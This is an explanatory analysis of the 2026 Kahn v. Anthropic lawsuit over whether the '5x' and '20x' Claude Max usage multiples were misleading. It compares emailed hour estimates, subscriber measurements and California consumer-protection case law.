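The court record supports tbreak's account. In its November order, the court lists Kahn and Smith as plaintiffs in one case, under the number it gave Kahn's suit in June. The order cites a "Consolidated" complaint as item 37 on the docket, the court's list of filings. Anthropic's motion to dismiss is item 39. Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates* reported that motion, which Anthropic filed on 22 September, 14 days after the 8 September filing. Federal rules normally give a defendant 14 days to respond to an amended complaint, so the 8 September filing was almost certainly the consolidated complaint, and the "second suit" is part of Kahn's.

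Engadget's description may still have had some basis. Lawyers usually call a complaint "consolidated" when it combines separate suits, so Smith may have first filed his own.

| Date in 2026 | Filing | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Original complaint | Kahn alone, with five claims |
| 20 July (reported) | Amended complaint | Followed the 30-day notice period |
| 8 September | Consolidated complaint | Kahn and Smith, with six claims |
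| 22 September | Anthropic's motion to dismiss | Asked the court to dismiss every claim |
| 6 November | Court's order | Dismissed some claims, with leave to amend |

The sixth claim is that Anthropic breached the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other side of what a contract was meant to give them. The plaintiffs kept Kahn's 15 percent session and his table of weekly hours, but addressed the five-hour session more directly. In June, Kahn complained that Anthropic had not defined "session." By September, tbreak reported, the plaintiffs were accusing Anthropic of advertising "5x" and "20x" without clearly explaining its five-hour sessions and weekly caps. They can win on that accusation even if Max subscribers received exactly five or twenty times Pro's usage in every session.

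## How much more usage did the Max plans give?

Based on public evidence, Max 20x gave six to ten times Pro's weekly usage, and Max 5x gave three and a half to five times. The lower figures come from estimates that Anthropic emailed to subscribers in July 2025, and the higher ones from the weekly multiples on its pricing page in autumn 2026. A few users also measured their own allowances in early 2026, when Kahn was on Max. Nobody outside Anthropic can determine the exact multiples, because the company shows subscribers percentages and doesn't publish the limits behind them.

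### The hours in the July 2025 emails

When Anthropic announced the weekly limits, it sent subscribers on each plan a different email estimating how many hours of Claude Code "most" of them could expect per week. Kahn compares the three emails. The Max 5x hours also appear in the email that thebestmoshe posted at the time.

| Plan | Sonnet 4, hours a week | Opus 4, hours a week | Sonnet 4 hours that would match the advertised multiple |
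|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | 40 to 80 | Not stated | 40 to 80 |
| Max 5x | 140 to 280 | 15 to 35 | 200 to 400 |
| Max 20x | 240 to 480 | 24 to 40 | 800 to 1,600 |

For Sonnet 4, Max 5x gave 3.5 times as many weekly hours as Pro at both the low end (140 ÷ 40) and the high end (280 ÷ 80) of their ranges. Max 20x gave six times as many (240 ÷ 40 and 480 ÷ 80). Over a week, Max 5x therefore provided 70 percent of its advertised multiple and Max 20x provided 30 percent.

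Max 20x cost twice as much as Max 5x and gave 1.7 times as many Sonnet hours. It gave 1.6 times as many Opus hours at the bottom of the range and 1.1 times as many at the top. The advertised multiples imply four times as much usage. A subscriber at the top of the Opus range would have paid another $100 a month for five more hours a week, or about $4.65 per extra hour, compared with about 66 cents for each of the 35 weekly hours on Max 5x.

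The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited the Sonnet multiples of 3.5 and six in its November order. But a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss assumes the plaintiffs' facts are true, so nobody has yet tested these figures in court.

### "Six to eight times"

Kahn alleges that Max 20x delivers "six to eight times the usage of Pro". The six comes from Sonnet hours and the eight from Opus hours. Anthropic gave Pro subscribers no estimate of their Opus hours, so Kahn assumes that Pro provided one fifth of what Max 5x did, or 3 to 7 hours a week. On that assumption, Max 20x's 24 to 40 hours would be 8 times Pro's at the bottom of the range and 5.7 times at the top.

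This assumes that Max 5x gave the full five times Pro's usage, which Kahn denies elsewhere in the complaint. If Max 5x gave only 3.5 times Pro's Opus hours, as it did for Sonnet, Pro subscribers would have had about 4.3 to 10 hours. Max 20x would then have given 5.6 times Pro's hours at the low end of the range and 4 times at the high end. The assumption therefore favours Anthropic, and applying Kahn's own argument more consistently gives a lower multiple for Max 20x.

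Neither version is strong evidence. Anthropic set a separate weekly cap for Opus 4, which didn't have to follow the same ratios as the overall limit. If Max 20x provided twenty times Pro's Opus usage, Pro's allowance would have been only 1.2 to 2 hours a week. That seems low, since Max 5x would then have given at least 12 times Pro's Opus hours for five times the price, but it is consistent with the emails. The Sonnet figure is more reliable because Anthropic supplied both numbers.

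### "Save 50%"

Dividing each plan's price by its multiple gives the cost of a Pro-sized amount of usage:

| Basis for the multiple | Max 5x | Max 20x |
|---|---|---|
| As advertised (5 and 20) | $20.00 | $10.00 |
| July 2025 hours, Sonnet 4 (3.5 and 6) | $28.57 | $33.33 |
| November 2026 pricing page, weekly (5 and 10) | $20.00 | $20.00 |

Per hour of Sonnet use, Max 20x, the plan marked "Save 50%", cost 17 percent more than Max 5x and two thirds more than Pro on monthly billing, which was the cheapest of the three.

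Kahn makes the same comparison by the hour, dividing the monthly price by the weekly hours and then by 4.3 weeks. He puts an hour of Sonnet 4 at $0.05 to $0.11 on Pro, $0.08 to $0.16 on Max 5x and $0.09 to $0.19 on Max 20x. An hour of Opus 4 comes to $0.66 to $1.55 on Max 5x and $1.16 to $1.93 on Max 20x, which is 25 to 75 percent more.

Max 20x cost twice as much as Max 5x, so a subscriber who used the whole weekly allowance paid less per unit of usage only if that allowance was more than double the Max 5x allowance. Saving the full 50 percent required an allowance four times as large. The savings claim is easier to test than the "20x" claim because the test requires no information about Pro.

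Someone who did all their work in one or two very large sessions a week could still have gotten the full savings, because they would not have reached the weekly limit.

### Fewer full sessions in a week

Max subscribers could use fewer full sessions per week than Pro subscribers, because the Max plans raised the session limit more than the weekly limit in Sonnet hours. Max 5x had five times Pro's session limit but only 3.5 times its weekly limit, so it allowed 0.7 times as many full sessions (3.5 ÷ 5). Max 20x had 20 times the session limit and six times the weekly limit, so it allowed 0.3 times as many (6 ÷ 20). For example, if Pro's weekly limit covered ten full sessions, Max 5x's would cover seven and Max 20x's would cover three. Each full session on Max 20x provided as much usage as twenty on Pro, so the weekly total was still six times Pro's.

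This is why the judge could write that a Max 20x subscriber may reach the weekly limit sooner than someone on a cheaper plan. It happens to people who use their full allowance in each session. A Pro subscriber who upgraded and kept doing the same work would have used up the weekly allowance one-sixth as fast as before.

Kahn's own reading fits the pattern. Each full session used 15 percent of his weekly limit, so he had about 6.7 full sessions a week, enough to fill about one in five of the week's five-hour windows. Applying the ratios from the emails would give roughly 16 full sessions a week on Max 5x and 22 on Pro. But this calculation combines a reading from 2026 with estimates from 2025, and the measurements described below give a lower number for Max 5x.

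### How far to trust the hours

Anthropic wrote the emails a month before the limits took effect, so the hours were forecasts. The emails were also vague about what an hour meant. Tessl, a software company that covered the reaction, reported one user's complaint that Anthropic had switched to measuring usage by time without clearly explaining how it counted an hour. An agent that reads a large codebase for an hour uses many more tokens than one that edits a short script, which is presumably why the top of most ranges is double the bottom.

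The ratios between plans are more reliable than the hours themselves if Anthropic assumed the same kind of user for every plan, but it may not have. People who pay $200 a month probably have larger projects than Pro subscribers, and their agents probably use more tokens per hour. If Anthropic estimated each plan's hours from that plan's own subscribers, an hour on Max 20x represented more usage than an hour on Pro, so Max 20x gave more than six times as much usage as Pro.

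Anthropic seems more likely to have multiplied one plan's Sonnet hours to get the others than to have measured three separate groups of users, because the ratios between the plans are exactly the same at both ends of the ranges. The Opus ranges are less regular, and separate estimates for each plan might explain them better.

Some of the weekly figures also exceed the 168 hours in a week. The Sonnet range for Max 20x starts at 240 hours. Kahn presumes in a footnote that the figures add up the hours of several copies of Claude Code running at once. On that reading, 480 hours a week is almost three copies running nonstop.

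Not every subscriber could have noticed the shortfall. If the estimates were right, one agent running Sonnet 4 nonstop would never have reached Max 20x's weekly limit. Using the 800 to 1,600 hours that a twentyfold weekly limit implies would have taken five to ten agents running around the clock. The Opus 4 limit was much easier to reach, because one agent could use up 24 to 40 hours in an ordinary working week.

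The largest weakness of this evidence is its age. Kahn bought Max 5x in January 2026 and Max 20x in April, and by then Anthropic had replaced both models and adjusted the limits. The structure of the limits also seems to have changed. In July 2025 Anthropic announced a separate weekly cap for Opus, but a user who logged the limits in March 2026 found a separate cap for Sonnet.

### What users measured in early 2026

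Dobrushskiy's *Claude Max $100 vs $200* is the most careful public comparison of the two Max plans. It uses data from Botfarm, a program that assigns programming tasks to Claude Code agents. About once a minute, Botfarm queried Anthropic's servers for the percentage of the session limit and of the weekly limit that the account had used. Dobrushskiy was on Max 5x from 22 February, switched to Max 20x on 28 February, and had 3,664 readings by 1 March.

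Dobrushskiy counted the sessions used by adding up every rise in the session percentage. If it climbed to 60 percent, reset and climbed to 40 percent, that counted as one full session. Dobrushskiy then divided the weekly percentage by this total to get the share of the weekly limit that a full session would use.

| Plan and period | Length | Full sessions' worth of use | Weekly limit used | Share of the week per full session |
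|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max 5x, first cycle | 5.1 days | 9.76 | 80% | 8.2% |
| Max 5x, second cycle | 0.9 days | 3.15 | 28% | 8.9% |
| Max 20x | 1.9 days | 1.46 | 22% | 15.1% |

A week on Max 20x therefore covered 6.6 full sessions, almost exactly what Kahn alleges. A week on Max 5x covered 11 or 12. Dobrushskiy assumed that a Max 20x session was four times the size of a Max 5x session, as advertised, and concluded that the Max 20x weekly allowance was about 2.1 times that of Max 5x. The same calculation with the shorter Max 5x cycle gives 2.4.

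The match with Kahn's figure also suggests that he took his reading in the two weeks between his upgrade and 6 May, when Anthropic doubled Claude Code's session limits.

The Max 20x figures cover less than two days, and the account never used more than 47 percent of a session limit in that time, so the 15.1 percent is an extrapolation. About 95 percent of the work ran on Opus, and Dobrushskiy warns that the ratios may differ for other models. The ratio of 2.1 also depends on the assumption that the session limits differed by a factor of four.

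A second calculation from the same account avoids that assumption. In Botfarm's *The True Price of a Claude Max Weekly Limit (in API Dollars)*, Dobrushskiy priced the tokens from 80 coding tasks at API rates and compared the cost with the rise in the weekly usage percentage. On Max 5x, $152 of work used 28 percent of the weekly limit, while on Max 20x, $253 of work used 23 percent. The article puts a full week at about $523 on Max 5x and $1,100 on Max 20x, a ratio of 2.1. It also gives a figure of $5.44 per percentage point, which would make the Max 5x week worth $544 and lower the ratio to 2.0.

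The second calculation is only partly independent of the first, although Botfarm presents it as independent confirmation. Both use the same account, almost the same days and the same weekly percentages. But the second needs no session readings, and it gives nearly the same answer.

The two also provide a rough test of the session limits. Dividing the cost of the work by the number of sessions used gives about $48 for a full session on Max 5x and $173 on Max 20x. That is 3.6 times as much, reasonably close to the advertised four. Dobrushskiy also used Claude Code by hand during both periods, which counted toward the percentages but not the costs and could explain the difference. So the session allowance seems to have grown roughly as Anthropic advertised, while the weekly allowance only doubled.

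In March 2026 another user, aray07, posted on the forum Hacker News about a program that records the limit information passing between Claude Code and Anthropic's servers. From 11 sessions on Max 20x, aray07 estimated that a full session was worth $120 to $280 and a full week $1,300 to $1,900. The session range includes the $173 from Dobrushskiy's data, but the whole weekly range is above $1,100.

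Both could be right. Botfarm calls its totals lower bounds because of the unrecorded work. The mix of tokens also affects the dollar value. aray07 found that 95 percent of the tokens were cache reads, which cost money at API prices but barely counted toward the limits. Someone whose agents reread more cached material would get a higher dollar value from the same share of the weekly limit. The midpoints of aray07's ranges imply about eight full sessions a week, slightly more than Kahn or Dobrushskiy found.

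The research firm SemiAnalysis did not extrapolate. According to Tom's Guide's *'The math doesn't work'*, it ran long coding tasks on AI subscriptions until they reached the weekly cap, then priced the tokens at API rates. In the most extreme case, the usage was worth about 70 times the subscription price. Botfarm's estimate for Max 20x, $4,730 a month, is about 24 times the price. These totals suggest that heavy users got far more for their money than they would have through the API. They don't resolve Kahn's complaint, because a plan can be much cheaper than the API and still provide much less than twenty times Pro's usage.

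The evidence on the two Max plans points the same way whatever the method:

| Evidence | Date | Weekly usage, Max 20x compared with Max 5x | Cost per unit, Max 20x compared with Max 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised multiples | Until October 2026 | 4 times | 50% less |
| Anthropic's emails, Sonnet 4 | July 2025 | 1.7 times | 17% more |
| Anthropic's emails, Opus 4 | July 2025 | 1.1 to 1.6 times | 25 to 75% more |
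| Subscriber using ccusage, quoted by Kahn | Undated | 1.4 to 2.5 times | From 43% more to 20% less |
| Dobrushskiy, from session percentages | February to March 2026 | 2.2 to 2.4 times | 8 to 15% less |
| Botfarm, from API prices | February to March 2026 | 2.0 to 2.1 times | Up to 5% less |
| Anthropic's pricing page | November 2026 | 2 times | The same |

Even at the highest estimate, 2.5 times, a subscriber who used the whole week's allowance would have saved only 20 percent. The advertised saving of 50 percent is hard to defend for anyone who regularly reached the weekly limit.

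### Six times Pro, or ten?

None of these users measured Pro, so they can't directly compare Max 20x with it. At 2.1 times the weekly usage of Max 5x, Max 20x gave about 7.4 times Pro's usage if Max 5x still gave 3.5 times Pro's, and about 10.5 times if Max 5x gave the full five times.

By November 2026, the plan gave the full five times the usage, according to Anthropic's help page for Max. EconoTimes reported that the renaming left the weekly allowances unchanged, so the old Max 5x must have given the same amount just before it was renamed.

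Either Anthropic changed the plans' relative limits after July 2025, or the emailed hours understated Max from the start. The temporary increase of May 2026 can't explain the difference, because Anthropic raised the Pro and Max limits by the same 50 percent. An earlier change could explain it. Dobrushskiy mentions that Anthropic changed the limits in September 2025, but gives no details.

A Max 20x buyer who expected twenty times Pro's weekly usage got 30 percent of that amount according to the emailed hours, or 50 percent according to the later figures. Whether Max 5x fell short at all depends on which figures applied. If the plan already gave five times Pro's weekly usage when Solomon Smith bought it, Smith received the advertised multiple per week as well as per session.

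Anthropic's records of each plan's limits would settle this question, but a usage reading from anyone on Pro in February or March 2026 would help if it showed how much of the weekly limit a full session used. That share would have been about 4.5 percent if Max 20x gave six times Pro's weekly usage, and about 7.5 percent if it gave ten times.

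## How does Anthropic answer the accusation?

Anthropic mainly argues that Max subscribers got what it advertised. It says "5x" and "20x" describe how much more subscribers can do in one five-hour session than someone on Pro. It also says that its website disclosed the weekly limits and that it "never promised" fixed usage rates.

Anthropic has made its case almost entirely in court. It declined to comment in June, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic lawsuit says it oversold the usage on its $200 Claude Max*. *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company did not immediately respond to Courthouse News after the November ruling. It did not immediately respond to Reuters either.

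### The August and September motions

Anthropic filed two motions to dismiss, the first in August 2026, before Solomon Smith joined the case. In that motion, Anthropic argued that its plan terms clearly referred to extra use per session and would not have misled a reasonable consumer, as the legal news service Mealey's reported in *Anthropic* (2026). The company said Kahn's reading required "impermissible leaps" and asked for dismissal with prejudice, which would have stopped Kahn from rewriting his claims and trying again.

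The consolidated complaint of 8 September replaced the version Anthropic had challenged, so Anthropic filed a new motion on 22 September. According to Law360, it told the court that the subscribers were ignoring the actual wording of its promises, and called the case a "failed effort to accuse Anthropic of deception".

In its September motion, Anthropic also made two arguments unrelated to sessions. According to the order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic argued that a Max subscription is neither a "good" nor a "service" under California's Consumers Legal Remedies Act, and that Kahn and Smith are not "consumers" under the act. The court decided this second motion in November.

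### Why the multiple might describe a session

The best support for Anthropic's reading is how it described Pro, its cheaper plan. In September 2025, Anthropic offered Pro subscribers at least five times the free service's usage "per session" at peak hours. Max offered a multiple of Pro's usage, so a reader who knew how Anthropic measured Pro could expect it to measure Max the same way. The estimates for Max, 225 and 900 messages, also covered five hours.

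The early history of Max also helps Anthropic. When the plan launched in April 2025, Anthropic's help page explained what a session was and warned that Anthropic might limit access for anyone who used more than 50 sessions a month. At five hours each, 50 sessions come to 250 hours a month, or about 58 hours a week. So even before the weekly limits, Anthropic treated the size of a session and the number of sessions separately, and applied the multiple to the size.

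Similarly, a broadband provider could sell a connection twenty times faster than its basic one, with a monthly data cap only six times higher. The speed claim would still be true, even for a customer who hit the cap.

But broadband companies state speed in megabits per second, a unit that includes a period of time. "Usage" sounds like an amount, and Anthropic displayed it next to a monthly price. The plaintiffs make this their main reply, arguing that someone who pays by the month will expect the multiple to cover the month.

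Kahn also alleges, as a fallback, that buyers would at least expect the multiple to apply over a week. The ratio is the same over a week or a month, because a plan that allows six times Pro's usage every week also allows six times as much over four weeks. Anthropic therefore gains little by pointing out that its plans had weekly limits but no monthly one.

### Where Anthropic wrote "per session"

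Anthropic did attach the words "per session" to the multiple, but only on some pages and at some times.

| Date | Page | How Anthropic stated the multiple |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Help page on Max usage | "20x more usage than Pro" |
| July 2025 | Help page on Max usage | "20x more usage than Pro" |
| Late July 2025 | Sales page for Max | "20x more usage per session than Pro" |
| November 2025 | Help page on Max prices | "20 times more usage than the Pro plan" |
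| December 2025 | Help page on Max usage | "20x more usage per session than Pro" |
| May 2026 | Plans page | "5x or 20x more usage than Pro" |
| June 2026, in Kahn's complaint | Payment page | "20x more usage than Pro" |
| November 2026 | Help page on Max (formerly Max 5x) | Five times Pro's usage "every five hours and every week" |

Anthropic's best document is its July 2025 sales page, which listed Max 20x at $200 a month and showed the per-session multiple beside the price. A buyer who read both could hardly take the multiple as a promise about monthly usage.

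Even there, Anthropic didn't explain what a session was. It also used the word in its everyday sense, inviting customers to "Run multiple research sessions daily". Someone new to Claude could have thought a session meant one sitting or one conversation. They would have known that the multiple didn't apply to a month, but not that it applied to a five-hour period.

Kahn may never have seen this page. He upgraded in January and April 2026, and it is unclear whether the page was still online in that form. An existing subscriber could also upgrade in the desktop app without visiting a separate sales page. The plaintiffs reply that none of the app's upgrade screens mentioned sessions.

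The July page is also a problem for Anthropic, because it shows that the company knew how to make the period clear in two words and could have put them on the payment page.

The help page on Max usage had a different gap. In the July 2025 version, Anthropic defined a session as five hours but did not say that the usage multiple applied per session. In the December version, Anthropic wrote "per session" but had removed the section defining the term. Readers could still work out the length from the statement that the session-based limit reset every five hours. Kahn complains that the version he reproduces in 2026 left "session" undefined.

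Anthropic did not use "per session" on its November 2025 help page about Max prices. That weakens the argument that its terms were clear, since a customer who checked one help article for the price and another for the usage could find two different descriptions of the same plan.

After the renaming, Anthropic named both periods for the $100 plan. Radar Digital's *Anthropic faces lawsuit over Claude Max 20x advertising* (2026) notes that this change came after the disputed advertising. A company can improve its wording without admitting that the old version misled anyone, but the new line is only a few words longer than the old one.

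### The notice on the sales page

Anthropic also argues that it told customers the plans had limits. According to the court, one of the main sales pages had an asterisk after "more usage" that led to a qualifying statement. Kahn found the notice, "Usage limits apply", on both the Claude.com landing page and the plans page.

In May 2026, Anthropic's list of Pro features also had an asterisk after "More usage". Because the notice applied equally to Pro, a buyer couldn't learn from it how Anthropic measured the difference between Pro and Max.

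The notice that "usage limits apply" is consistent with either side's reading. A buyer who expects twenty times Pro's monthly usage still expects a limit, so the notice would not change that expectation. The buyer would need to know that one of the limits was less than twenty times Pro's.

The argument that everyone could have known about the weekly limits has the same problem. The Next Web described the limits as "real and not secret", and Anthropic had emailed its subscribers about them in July 2025. But Anthropic had not published a comparison of the weekly limits on different plans. The article also contrasted the individual plans with Anthropic's enterprise plans, which gave companies detailed usage analytics and spending caps.

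### The help pages

The clearest explanation was on the help page for Max. Constantin reported that the judge described the per-session disclosure as "two hyperlinks away" from the main sales pages. The judge did not accept the disclosure as a reason to end the case.

Kahn argues that these pages were "outside the sales funnel" because customers could subscribe without opening them. This understates Anthropic's position, since an asterisk signals that there is more to read, and someone about to spend $200 a month on extra usage has good reason to look up how the company measures it. But the first link led to general advice on how to make a usage allowance last, so even a careful buyer might have stopped there.

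Kahn also argues that even a buyer who reached the Max page would expect the multiple to cover a month, or at least a week. This is his weakest reply, because the page mentioned sessions and separately explained that weekly limits reset after seven days. A careful reader would suspect that a multiple "per session" might not apply to the week, but might still have assumed that Anthropic had raised both limits by the same factor.

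### "Never promised"

Anthropic has good evidence that it did not promise a fixed amount of usage. In December 2025 it presented its message counts as estimates "based on how Claude works today" and reserved the right to impose weekly and monthly caps "at our discretion". It warned in its July 2025 emails that the weekly hours would vary, and it stated on the plans page that prices and plans could change.

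Anthropic also told the court that its website disclosed how it could adjust the limits, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, which relayed a Reuters report in *每月200美元却不是20倍？* (2026).

These points don't fully answer Kahn, who complains about the ratio between two plans. Anthropic can have the right to change the amounts and still promise to keep the ratio. The points would be a good answer to a subscriber who demanded 480 hours of Sonnet every week.

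The weekly limits were already in force when Kahn first bought Max. If Max gave less than the advertised multiple over a week, it did so from the day he paid, not because of a later change. Anthropic's right to adjust the limits is therefore more useful against someone who bought Max in spring 2025, before the weekly limits existed, than against Kahn.

The plaintiffs also claimed that Anthropic used that right unfairly by tightening limits during billing periods that customers had already paid for. The judge rejected that claim in November.

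New customers also had to accept Anthropic's Consumer Terms, and the payment page linked to them again. Kahn quotes only the clause that applies California law and sends disputes to San Francisco courts, to argue that California law should protect subscribers in every state. The statements about adjustable limits quoted above come from the help pages and the plans page. Anthropic would have to show that customers agreed to those statements to use them as contract terms. But if the plans page is part of the contract, the plaintiffs can argue that its "20x more usage than Pro" is too.

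### Which reading is more natural?

The phrase "20x more usage than Pro" doesn't mention a period. A buyer has to add "per month" to read it as Kahn does or "per session" to read it as Anthropic does, so Anthropic's objection to Kahn's "leaps" applies to its own reading as well.

How easily a buyer would do either depends on what they already knew. Someone new to Claude saw a monthly price on the purchase screens and no mention of five-hour sessions, so the monthly reading is much more natural for them.

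An experienced subscriber knew about sessions from running into the session limit. Claude's usage page has labelled one of its bars "Current session", as 林 noted, and a subscriber who kept filling that bar could reasonably take "20x more usage" to mean a session limit twenty times as large. Kahn had used Claude for ten months when he bought Max 20x, so Anthropic's reading is more plausible for him than for a newcomer. But experienced subscribers also had a bar for the weekly limit, and the advertisement didn't specify which limit would increase.

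The plaintiffs' reading is less natural for the July 2025 estimates, because a twentyfold weekly limit would have been enough to keep five to ten agents running day and night. Anthropic had introduced the weekly limits partly to stop people from running Claude around the clock, so it probably didn't mean to offer that much for $200 a month. But a customer who hadn't seen the estimates for Pro couldn't have known that the literal promise was so large.

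Anthropic's reading, that the multiple applies only to each session, is hardest to reconcile with its advertised "Save 50%" on a monthly price. That claim was true only if Max 20x provided four times as much usage as Max 5x. Sessions four times larger would provide that much if subscribers could use up the same number of them on both plans, but Dobrushskiy's measurements suggest that heavy users could not.

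## What must the plaintiffs prove under California law?

Three of Karl Kahn and Solomon Smith's six claims rest on California's consumer protection statutes. For those, they need to show that enough reasonable buyers could read "20x more usage than Pro" as usage per month. They don't have to prove that this is the only possible reading. The other three claims come from the general law of misrepresentation and contract. The two contract claims depend on what Anthropic agreed to provide.

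### The reasonable consumer test

The three statutes are the Consumers Legal Remedies Act (CLRA), the False Advertising Law (FAL) and the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). Courts judge deceptive advertising under all three by the same standard, the reasonable consumer test. Judge Milan Smith (2025) wrote in *Bodenburg v. Apple Inc.* that the test requires a probability that the advertising could mislead a significant portion of the public, or of the customers it targets, when they act reasonably. Judge Smith sits on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose published decisions bind the judge in Kahn's case.

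The four complaints Kahn quotes show that some customers were confused, but a few confused customers are not enough to prove the plaintiffs' case. A survey of buyers would be better evidence of how common the confusion is.

The statutes prohibit false advertising and also true statements that tend to mislead, so Anthropic can't win these claims just by proving that Max 20x gave twenty times Pro's usage in every session.

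What counts as reasonable depends partly on the product. The Ninth Circuit rejected a claim about Trader Joe's "100% New Zealand Manuka Honey", although only about 60 percent came from manuka flowers. The court reasoned that buyers of a specialty honey would know that bees visit other flowers, and that the low price and the grade on the label suggested a lower manuka content. In *Whiteside v. Kimberly Clark Corp*, Judge Ronald Gould (2024) contrasted those buyers with parents buying baby wipes, who have no reason to study a label as closely.

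Max buyers probably fall somewhere in between. Someone about to spend $200 a month on a coding agent is likely to check the details, and Anthropic could argue that nobody should expect that price to cover five to ten agents running day and night. But few people know what it costs to run Claude, so this argument may be weaker than one based on common knowledge, such as how bees behave.

### When fine print counts

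Companies often put their main claim in large type and its qualification somewhere else. If the main claim could plausibly mislead people by itself, a judge ignores the qualification on a motion to dismiss, though a jury may consider it later. If the main claim is ambiguous, the judge reads the two together and can dismiss the case if the qualification is clear.

Gould held that a label is ambiguous only if reasonable consumers would *necessarily* need more information before deciding what it claims. A label isn't ambiguous just because they could have turned the package over to learn more. Gould rejected the argument of Kimberly-Clark, the baby wipes maker, that a label is ambiguous whenever it has two possible meanings.

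The results of earlier cases look fairly consistent under that rule:

| Product | Main claim | Information elsewhere | Claim survived? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit Juice Snacks | Pictures of various fruits | Ingredients list with none of those fruits | Yes |
| One A Day vitamins | The name | Directions to take two a day | Yes |
| Nature Fusion shampoo | The name and a picture of an avocado | Ingredients list with synthetic ingredients | No |
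| Huggies wipes, no asterisk | "Plant-based" | "Natural and synthetic ingredients" on the back | Yes |
| Huggies wipes, with asterisk | "Plant-based" | "70%+ by weight" on the front, plus the back label | No |
| Apple's iCloud+ | "Additional storage" | Total storage for each plan | No |

The vitamin case is a useful comparison because it also concerned an amount per period. Some careful buyers might have read the directions, but others could reasonably take the name literally, so the claim survived. But the vitamin maker stated the period, a day, while Anthropic's main sales line had none.

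The blog post *"Plant-based" is plausibly misleading without qualification; can asterisks save the day?* (2024) criticises this approach, noting that consumer protection laws don't use the word "ambiguous". Judges created the distinction, and it is hard to apply to a phrase like "20x more usage", which has a precise number but no time period.

### Whiteside and the baby wipes

Summer Whiteside bought Huggies Natural Care wipes every two weeks for five months. The front label had the words "plant-based" and pictures of leaves, but the wipes contained synthetic ingredients. On some versions, an asterisk led to the words "70%+ by weight" elsewhere on the front.

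The Ninth Circuit let the case continue only for the labels without an asterisk. Gould wrote that an asterisk alone warns buyers of a qualification, so they can't reasonably assume the product is 100 percent plant-based.

This helps Anthropic because one of its main sales pages had an asterisk after "more usage", according to the Northern District of California's November order in *Kahn v. Anthropic PBC*. But Kimberly-Clark's note corrected the specific impression its label gave by stating how much of the product came from plants. Anthropic's note, "Usage limits apply", didn't explain how the multiple worked. A comparable note would have been "per five-hour session".

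Kimberly-Clark also had help from the Federal Trade Commission's guides on environmental marketing, which California has made part of its own law. The guides recommend qualifying environmental claims, for example with a percentage, and a company that follows them has a defence. Anthropic has no similar guide for AI usage to rely on.

Kahn's payment page looks more like the wipes label without an asterisk, because it showed the multiples beside the prices without the limits notice. According to Kahn, that notice appeared only on the two previous pages.

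### Bodenburg and the missing five gigabytes

Apple's terms gave every iCloud account 5 gigabytes of free storage and offered "additional storage" for purchase. Lisa Bodenburg paid $2.99 a month for a 200-gigabyte plan, which she thought would be added to her free 5 gigabytes. She expected 205 gigabytes in total but got 200.

The trial court dismissed her amended complaint without letting her rewrite it again, and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Smith held that her expectation came only from a possible ambiguity, not from an express promise by Apple. Apple's plan descriptions also removed any doubt by stating each plan's total storage.

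Anthropic can similarly argue that Kahn has to add "per month" to its "20x more usage", just as Bodenburg had to add "200 GB" to Apple's "additional storage". Judge Smith also gave *Whiteside* little weight because its rule was specific to product labels. That reasoning could apply to Anthropic, which, like Apple, sells an online subscription.

In *Whiteside*, Gould explained that plaintiffs only have to make a plausible case that an ordinary consumer would see one clear, deceptive meaning. Judge Smith quoted *Whiteside* in *Bodenburg*, writing that to survive dismissal, Bodenburg had to show that Apple's statements would be "unambiguously deceptive to an ordinary consumer". Without Gould's explanation, that requirement might seem to rule out every phrase with two meanings, in which case Kahn would probably lose too.

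The facts of the two cases also differ in ways that help Kahn. Apple delivered the 200 gigabytes it advertised and told buyers the exact total, while Anthropic's help pages never gave the ratio between the plans' weekly limits. Bodenburg received 2.4 percent less storage than she expected. Kahn says Max 20x fell short by 60 to 70 percent over a week, and even Anthropic's later figures imply a 50 percent shortfall.

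*Bodenburg* also involved nothing like "Save 50%," an express numerical claim displayed beside a monthly price. Of all Anthropic's advertising, that claim is the hardest to defend with *Bodenburg*.

### The Consumers Legal Remedies Act

To win under the CLRA, the plaintiffs must prove that Anthropic used a deceptive practice the act prohibits, that they were consumers buying goods or services, and that the practice harmed them. Kahn says he saw and relied on the usage multiples and the savings claim before paying.

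He accuses Anthropic of four practices on the act's list:

- misrepresenting the characteristics, benefits or quantities of a product
- advertising something with no intention of selling it as advertised
- advertising something with no intention of meeting the demand a seller should expect, without disclosing that the quantity is limited
- stating that a customer has received what the seller described when they haven't

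The first fits best because the dispute is about a quantity. The second and third also require proof of what Anthropic intended, and the third seems better suited to a shop that advertises a sale with only a few items in stock.

Anthropic argues that Max is neither a good nor a service. The act doesn't cover everything people buy. California's Supreme Court held in 2009 that life insurance is neither a good nor a service. The act defines goods as tangible items, so software and online access don't easily qualify.

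Kahn's main answer is that Max is a service, because it performs work for subscribers and Anthropic calls its products "services" in its Consumer Terms. As a fallback, he argues that Max is tangible because it physically changes computer hardware. This argument is much weaker, because Claude runs on Anthropic's computers, which subscribers never receive. The service argument seems right, and the judge rejected Anthropic's objection in November.

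The second requirement is harder for Kahn to meet. The act protects only people who buy for personal, family or household purposes, and Max's heaviest users are often programmers. Someone who uses Claude Code to build an app for a client is a business user, even on an individual plan, while someone who builds the same app as a hobby is a consumer.

Kahn says his use was personal, but he also complains that the limits forced him to stop his "work" or buy more usage to finish it. He could mean a hobby project, but he could also mean his job. In his favour, Anthropic sold Max under its Consumer Terms and had separate Team and Enterprise plans for businesses. This shows that Anthropic expected consumers to buy Max, but it doesn't prove that Kahn's own use was personal.

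When a claim alleges deception, federal courts also require the plaintiff to state who made the misleading statement, what it was, and when, where and how they made it. Bodenburg's complaint didn't include the date she bought her plan, which Smith thought she could have fixed. Kahn gives the dates of all his purchases. Whiteside attached dozens of labels, which was acceptable because she identified the one on the product she bought. Kahn could likewise strengthen his claim by identifying the exact version of the page he saw each time.

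### The False Advertising and Unfair Competition Laws

The FAL prohibits statements that a seller knows, or with reasonable care should know, are untrue or misleading. The plaintiffs don't have to prove that Anthropic meant to deceive anyone. They also don't have to show that they used Max for personal purposes, so a freelance programmer could bring this claim.

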